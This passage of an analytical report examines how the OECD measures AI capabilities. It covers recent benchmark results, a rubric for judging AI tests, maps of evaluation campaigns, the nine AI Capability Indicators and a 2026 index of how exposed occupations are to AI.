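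The difficulty remains with models newer than GPT-5. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their research institute, Epoch AI, which required gathering context and using tools. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work such as designing a graphic. Hong and colleagues stress that "a 65% score is still a failed task". The OECD's share of capabilities has the same problem. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. Epoch had dropped one charting task because AI could usually do it, so the remaining tasks somewhat understate what AI can do at Epoch.

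AI's results on design work depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports scores of 95.9% for that model and 67.5% for Claude Fable 5 on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design (CAD) benchmark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test based on freelance projects, including CAD, architecture and video, in which human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Only some of those projects involve CAD, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are good reason not to treat a high CAD score as proof that AI can complete a designer's whole assignment.

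The human standard is also changing as experts use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts on the GDPval tasks, using another AI model as the judge. GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who had worked without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat those who had used it. The 2022 survey asked what level a person needs for a task without specifying the person's tools, which now make a large difference in office work.

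### Manual and care work

GDPval excludes physical work, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that freelancers can deliver digitally, so neither can be used to check the experts' ratings of the tasks involving the patient or the hair. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that, on the OECD's own 2026 exposure measure, current AI most closely matches office and administrative support.

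Robotics tests have begun to address the experts' concern about unpredictable surroundings. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a memorised routine is unlikely to be enough.

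A good result on simulated household or factory tasks would count against the view that robots can work only in fixed surroundings. It would be much weaker evidence about chemically waving hair or lifting a patient, because simulated tasks do not test whether a robot can handle a real person safely. Experts rated AI low on those two tasks because flexible materials and contact with the body are difficult for robots, and progress in office software is no reason to raise those ratings.

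## Direct tests of AI and the path to the OECD AI Capability Indicators

When the AIFS project began, the team expected experts to draw on direct test results in their ratings but did not plan to build indicators from those results. Elliott attributes the later decision to do so partly to the experts, who had doubts about human tests and naturally described AI's abilities by referring to benchmarks and their known flaws. Expert time was also scarce, while AI researchers had already produced thousands of direct measures.

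To use those measures, the team had to select good ones, sort them by capability and combine the results into a few figures comparable with human skills. It commissioned a separate study of each problem.

### A rubric for choosing tests

To help select tests, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo drew up 18 facets for describing any test of AI, adapting ideas from psychological testing. Some facets have a preferred value (a reliable test is better than an unreliable one, for example), while others only describe the test.

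| Group | Question | Examples of facets |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the test measure what it should? | General capability or a single task; contamination by other skills; realism |
| Consistency | Does it do so effectively and verifiably? | Similar scores on repetition; automatic or manual scoring; fixed or varied questions |
| Fairness | Does it treat all test takers equally? | Bias towards certain technologies; AI working alone or with people |

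Four students of AI tried the rubric on 36 tests, including ImageNet, the SuperGLUE language benchmark and the RoboCup robot football competition. All four rated the first 13 tests, and two rated each of the other 23. They consistently agreed on factual matters, such as whether scoring was automatic. But they disagreed about whether a test measured a capability or just one task for between a third and half of the tests. They disagreed about as often on whether the result also depended on other skills and whether the test was representative of its subject.

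Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that raters can apply the facets relatively reliably. This is true of the factual facets, but raters had great difficulty telling which tests measure capabilities, which is what the OECD wanted to measure. The agreement figures may also be too high, because only unanimous ratings counted as agreement and two people are more likely than four to be unanimous. *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters of the first 23 tests also often disagreed about the tests' reliability, so the later finding that most of the 36 tests are reliable needs some caution.

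About a third of the tests also measured skills other than the ones they were meant to measure. This problem was especially common in language tests, because understanding a text takes many other abilities. It was also more common in tests of a capability than in tests of a single task, which is a difficulty for a project meant to produce a few broad measures. Only one of the 36 tests examined AI working with people, a serious gap for research on jobs.

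### The map of evaluation campaigns

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro worked on the sorting problem by mapping evaluation campaigns, which are organised efforts to test AI systems on set tasks. The campaigns took place at two public measurement institutes, the French Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The map covers language, computer vision and robotics. It separates tasks that people commonly do, such as translating a text, from intermediate steps, such as working out who is speaking when in a recording. The table gives some of the results.

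| Task | Institute and period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces on television | LNE, 2010–14 | Over 99% |
| Conversing about recipes | LNE, 2020–22 | About 60% with a set goal, under 30% in open dialogue |
| Translating news and other texts | LNE and NIST, 2001–15 | About 35% by automatic scoring, over 70% by human judgement |
| Weeding among maize and beans | LNE, 2018–22 | 20–80%, depending on crops and weather |
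| Inserting pegs, meshing gears and similar assembly | NIST, ongoing in 2023 | Under 20% when fully autonomous (estimate) |

These percentages are hard to combine, as the translation result shows. The automatic method accepts only one translation as correct, so it marks down good alternatives, and the same systems score twice as high when people judge them. Many of the campaigns had also ended years before Volume 2 appeared. The map is useful as a catalogue of what the institutes have tested, but it is a poor guide to what AI could do in 2023.

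It doesn't solve the problem of comparing AI with people either. Where people wrote the reference answers, Messina and colleagues set human performance at 100% by definition, because the organisers had removed the unclear cases. No group of ordinary people took the test. Messina and colleagues warn that using an answer key written by people is not the same as comparing AI with people.

The map has large gaps in reasoning, emotion perception and interaction with people. For automated reasoning, Messina and colleagues could not find even a shared task, a small test that a research community organises around a common dataset. They also report a lack of official benchmarks for AI in manufacturing, agriculture, finance, health care, science and transport. One cause is that companies usually pay for an evaluation only once a technology is fairly mature and has commercial potential. Direct measures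 are therefore most plentiful where AI already works to some degree, and an average across them would probably overstate AI's capabilities. Some gaps are getting attention. For example, NIST has designed a standard test apparatus for humanoid robots, according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026).

### A model of language competence

To explore how to combine test results, the team chose language, a field with many benchmarks. Yvette Graham reviewed the major ones and combined them into a single model of AI's language competence. According to the OECD, the model includes the expected human performance on each test, so readers can compare AI with humans across different areas of language.

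Graham later wrote the language scale for the OECD's indicators with Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro. Researchers usually divide language processing into roughly 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering, and the three sampled half of them. They also rated chatbots, placing the most advanced language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, at about level 3 of five, and Apple's assistant Siri at a low level 2 because it had less knowledge and weaker reasoning.

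### Elliott's case for combining tests and experts

After the three studies, Elliott lists the obstacles to relying on direct measures alone. The tests are scattered and follow no common classification. Researchers abandon a benchmark once AI can solve it, so a series of results soon ends. Some tests still lacked human comparisons and some skills were still not covered, the problems that had initially discouraged the team from using direct measures. Where human results exist, they often come from small samples or from experts, and AI researchers often test components that mean little for people.

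Elliott argues that the best source of evidence changes as AI advances. While a task is far beyond AI, nobody tests AI on it, so expert judgement is the only source. Once researchers start working on the task, their test results become the main source, though experts still have to choose among the tests and interpret them. After AI has solved the task, researchers stop testing it and expert judgement is again the only source. Elliott expects experts to agree fairly well about tasks that are clearly too hard or too easy for AI, and less well about tasks under current research, because some experts will have missed the latest results.

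BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of 204 language tasks from 444 contributors, was deliberately hard. Messina and colleagues report that people averaged around 80% while no model reached 20%. A direct measure therefore existed while AI was still far from human performance, earlier than Elliott's account suggests. But such low scores gave little indication of what AI would learn next, so experts could still contribute a lot.

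José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen used three BIG-bench tests for the OECD's later scale of metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Test scores alone would not have placed a model on the scale, so they first estimated how much metacognition each question required and then compared those estimates with language models' performance.

The last stage needs qualifying because researchers also abandon tests that AI has not solved. NIST's campaign on detecting and tracking news topics stopped after three rounds because its central concepts were vague and its goals were too ambitious for the technology of the time. Experts therefore have to find out why researchers abandoned a test before treating the task as solved. Elliott may also be too confident that experts will agree on easy tasks, since the numeracy ratings diverged even on easy questions when experts imagined different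 systems.

### The scales proposed in 2023

Elliott proposed scales in four broad areas: language, reasoning and problem solving, perception and movement, and social interaction. Example tasks would mark each level, and the team would keep only those that experts ranked consistently by difficulty. He proposed this because the three-level scale used for the occupational tasks had been vague and had failed. The new scales would extend well beyond current AI, at least to the level of human experts, so that readers could see which abilities AI still lacked. Small teams of specialists would link test results to the levels, and other specialists would check their work.

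Elliott also suggested dividing human capabilities by how people acquire them, which would connect AI's progress to decisions about education. Basic capabilities, such as reading and simple quantitative reasoning, usually come from school. Professional capabilities, such as advanced reasoning in medicine or plumbing, come from later education that only some people receive. Common capabilities, such as understanding speech, handling objects and getting on with others, mostly develop without formal teaching.

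| Where AI advances fastest | What it could mean for education |
|---|---|
| Common capabilities | More need for basic and professional skills, especially among workers who now rely on common ones |
| Basic and professional capabilities | Less need for the skills taught in formal education, and changes to its length and methods |
| Basic more than professional, or the reverse | A different balance between the two |
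| All three | Substantial numbers of people displaced from work, with no type of skill left as an obvious refuge |

Elliott thinks large-scale displacement is likely only in the last case. This is plausible for work as a whole, but an office clerk could lose their job through progress in basic capabilities alone. The clerk's chances of finding work that uses other capabilities depend on training and vacancies, which no measure of AI covers.

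### The nine indicators

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in beta on 3 June 2025. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the indicators, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The ratings date from November 2024. The table shows each rating with an example of what the OECD places one level higher.

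| Scale | AI's level | Example from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Dialogue that depends on context and wide knowledge |
| Social interaction | 2 | Co-ordinating turn-taking at an intersection |
| Problem solving | 2 | Science or mathematics problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | A humorous, personal wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Working out whether paperwork has all its attachments (level 4) |
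| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Household tasks in changing surroundings |
| Vision | 3 | Visual guidance for a robot doing varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Both transport and cleaning in a hospital |

A rating is meant to be the highest level at which any kind of AI system performs robustly. The level 2 rating for problem solving is based on symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to tasks such as planning deliveries. The OECD thought language models could take in problems at level 3, because they understand everyday language, but that the kinds of problem they could reliably handle were nearer level 1. No single system in 2024 achieved all the ratings in the table.

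The same number can also mean different things on different scales because the evidence varies. For vision, the specialists examined 120 applications and found half at level 2 and only three at level 4. They also collected judgements on 32 component abilities from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o. For knowledge, learning and memory, specialists mainly analysed how AI systems are designed. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, and the OECD is inconsistent about it. It places current systems at level 3 because their output can be surprising, but also says that most generative AI struggles to surprise.

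Some of the examples are also confusing. On the metacognition scale, a level 1 task is for a robot to judge whether it can cook a lactose-free soup and how long that will take, while a level 5 task is to find a file about an eclipse and e-mail it to someone. The levels measure only how much self-monitoring a task requires, but a policy maker could easily think they measure the difficulty of the whole task.

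The OECD acknowledges several limits of the indicators, including some that the peer review identified. Language and vision have been benchmarked for decades, while assessments of social interaction and creativity depend heavily on expert judgement. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The capabilities overlap, and the scales use benchmarks inconsistently and do not yet account for several AI systems working together. The OECD also wants to cover more capabilities. Its technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness that the team left out of the beta release.

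### What became of the proposals

The indicators keep the central idea of the 2023 volume, which was to use tests where good ones exist and expert judgement elsewhere. The team also kept the described levels, the specialist groups and the outside review. The four broad areas became nine scales. Tests such as PISA and PIAAC, which Elliott had wanted to keep as a source of example tasks, now serve mainly as inspiration for new AI tests.

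The nine scales do not preserve the division into basic, professional and common capabilities, and it would be hard to restore. For example, the language scale combines reading and writing, which people learn at school, with speech, which they mostly learn at home. There are therefore no separate indicators for Elliott's predictions about education.

The OECD planned to bring back expert surveys in a different form in 2026. A standing panel, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, would answer monthly questions about AI's capabilities instead of rating AI on long lists of test questions. The OECD also planned to begin developing tests for poorly covered levels in 2027. Other public bodies already test AI directly. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes voluntary testing agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and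 five leading AI companies.

The project has fallen behind on one of its original aims, regular updating. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said that the next edition would rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and promised an update in early 2026. As of June 2026, the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings. The delay matters because language models have improved greatly at mathematics and science since 2024, and their rating near level 1 for problem solving is now clearly too low, at least for problems that come with a full description.

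### From capabilities to occupations

In May 2026, the OECD published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. It compares AI's capabilities on the nine scales with what each occupation requires and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means AI is close to what the occupation requires. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that the measure covers roughly 900 occupations, and the OECD intends it to help assess AI's effects over the next 5 to 10 years.

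Office and administrative support is the closest match. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives gap values of 2.0 for production occupations, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and educational occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services. InvestmentNews overstates the results by presenting them as a ranking of immediate displacement risk. The OECD measures potential exposure, and whether jobs disappear also depends on costs, regulation and how employers organise work.

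The largest possible gap on a single five-level scale is four levels, so a value of 6.4 suggests that the index adds up gaps across several scales. If so, a low total can hide a decisive weakness. In a production job with a gap of 2.0, AI might fall slightly short in two abilities, or it might meet every requirement except dexterity and miss that by two levels, in which case it still could not do the job.

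The index also depends on when the AI ratings were made. The OECD had published no newer ones, so the "current" AI in the index is probably that of late 2024. Higher ratings for language and problem solving would narrow the gap for lawyers and teachers, but would change it little for firefighters, whose work also requires physical skill in unpredictable places.
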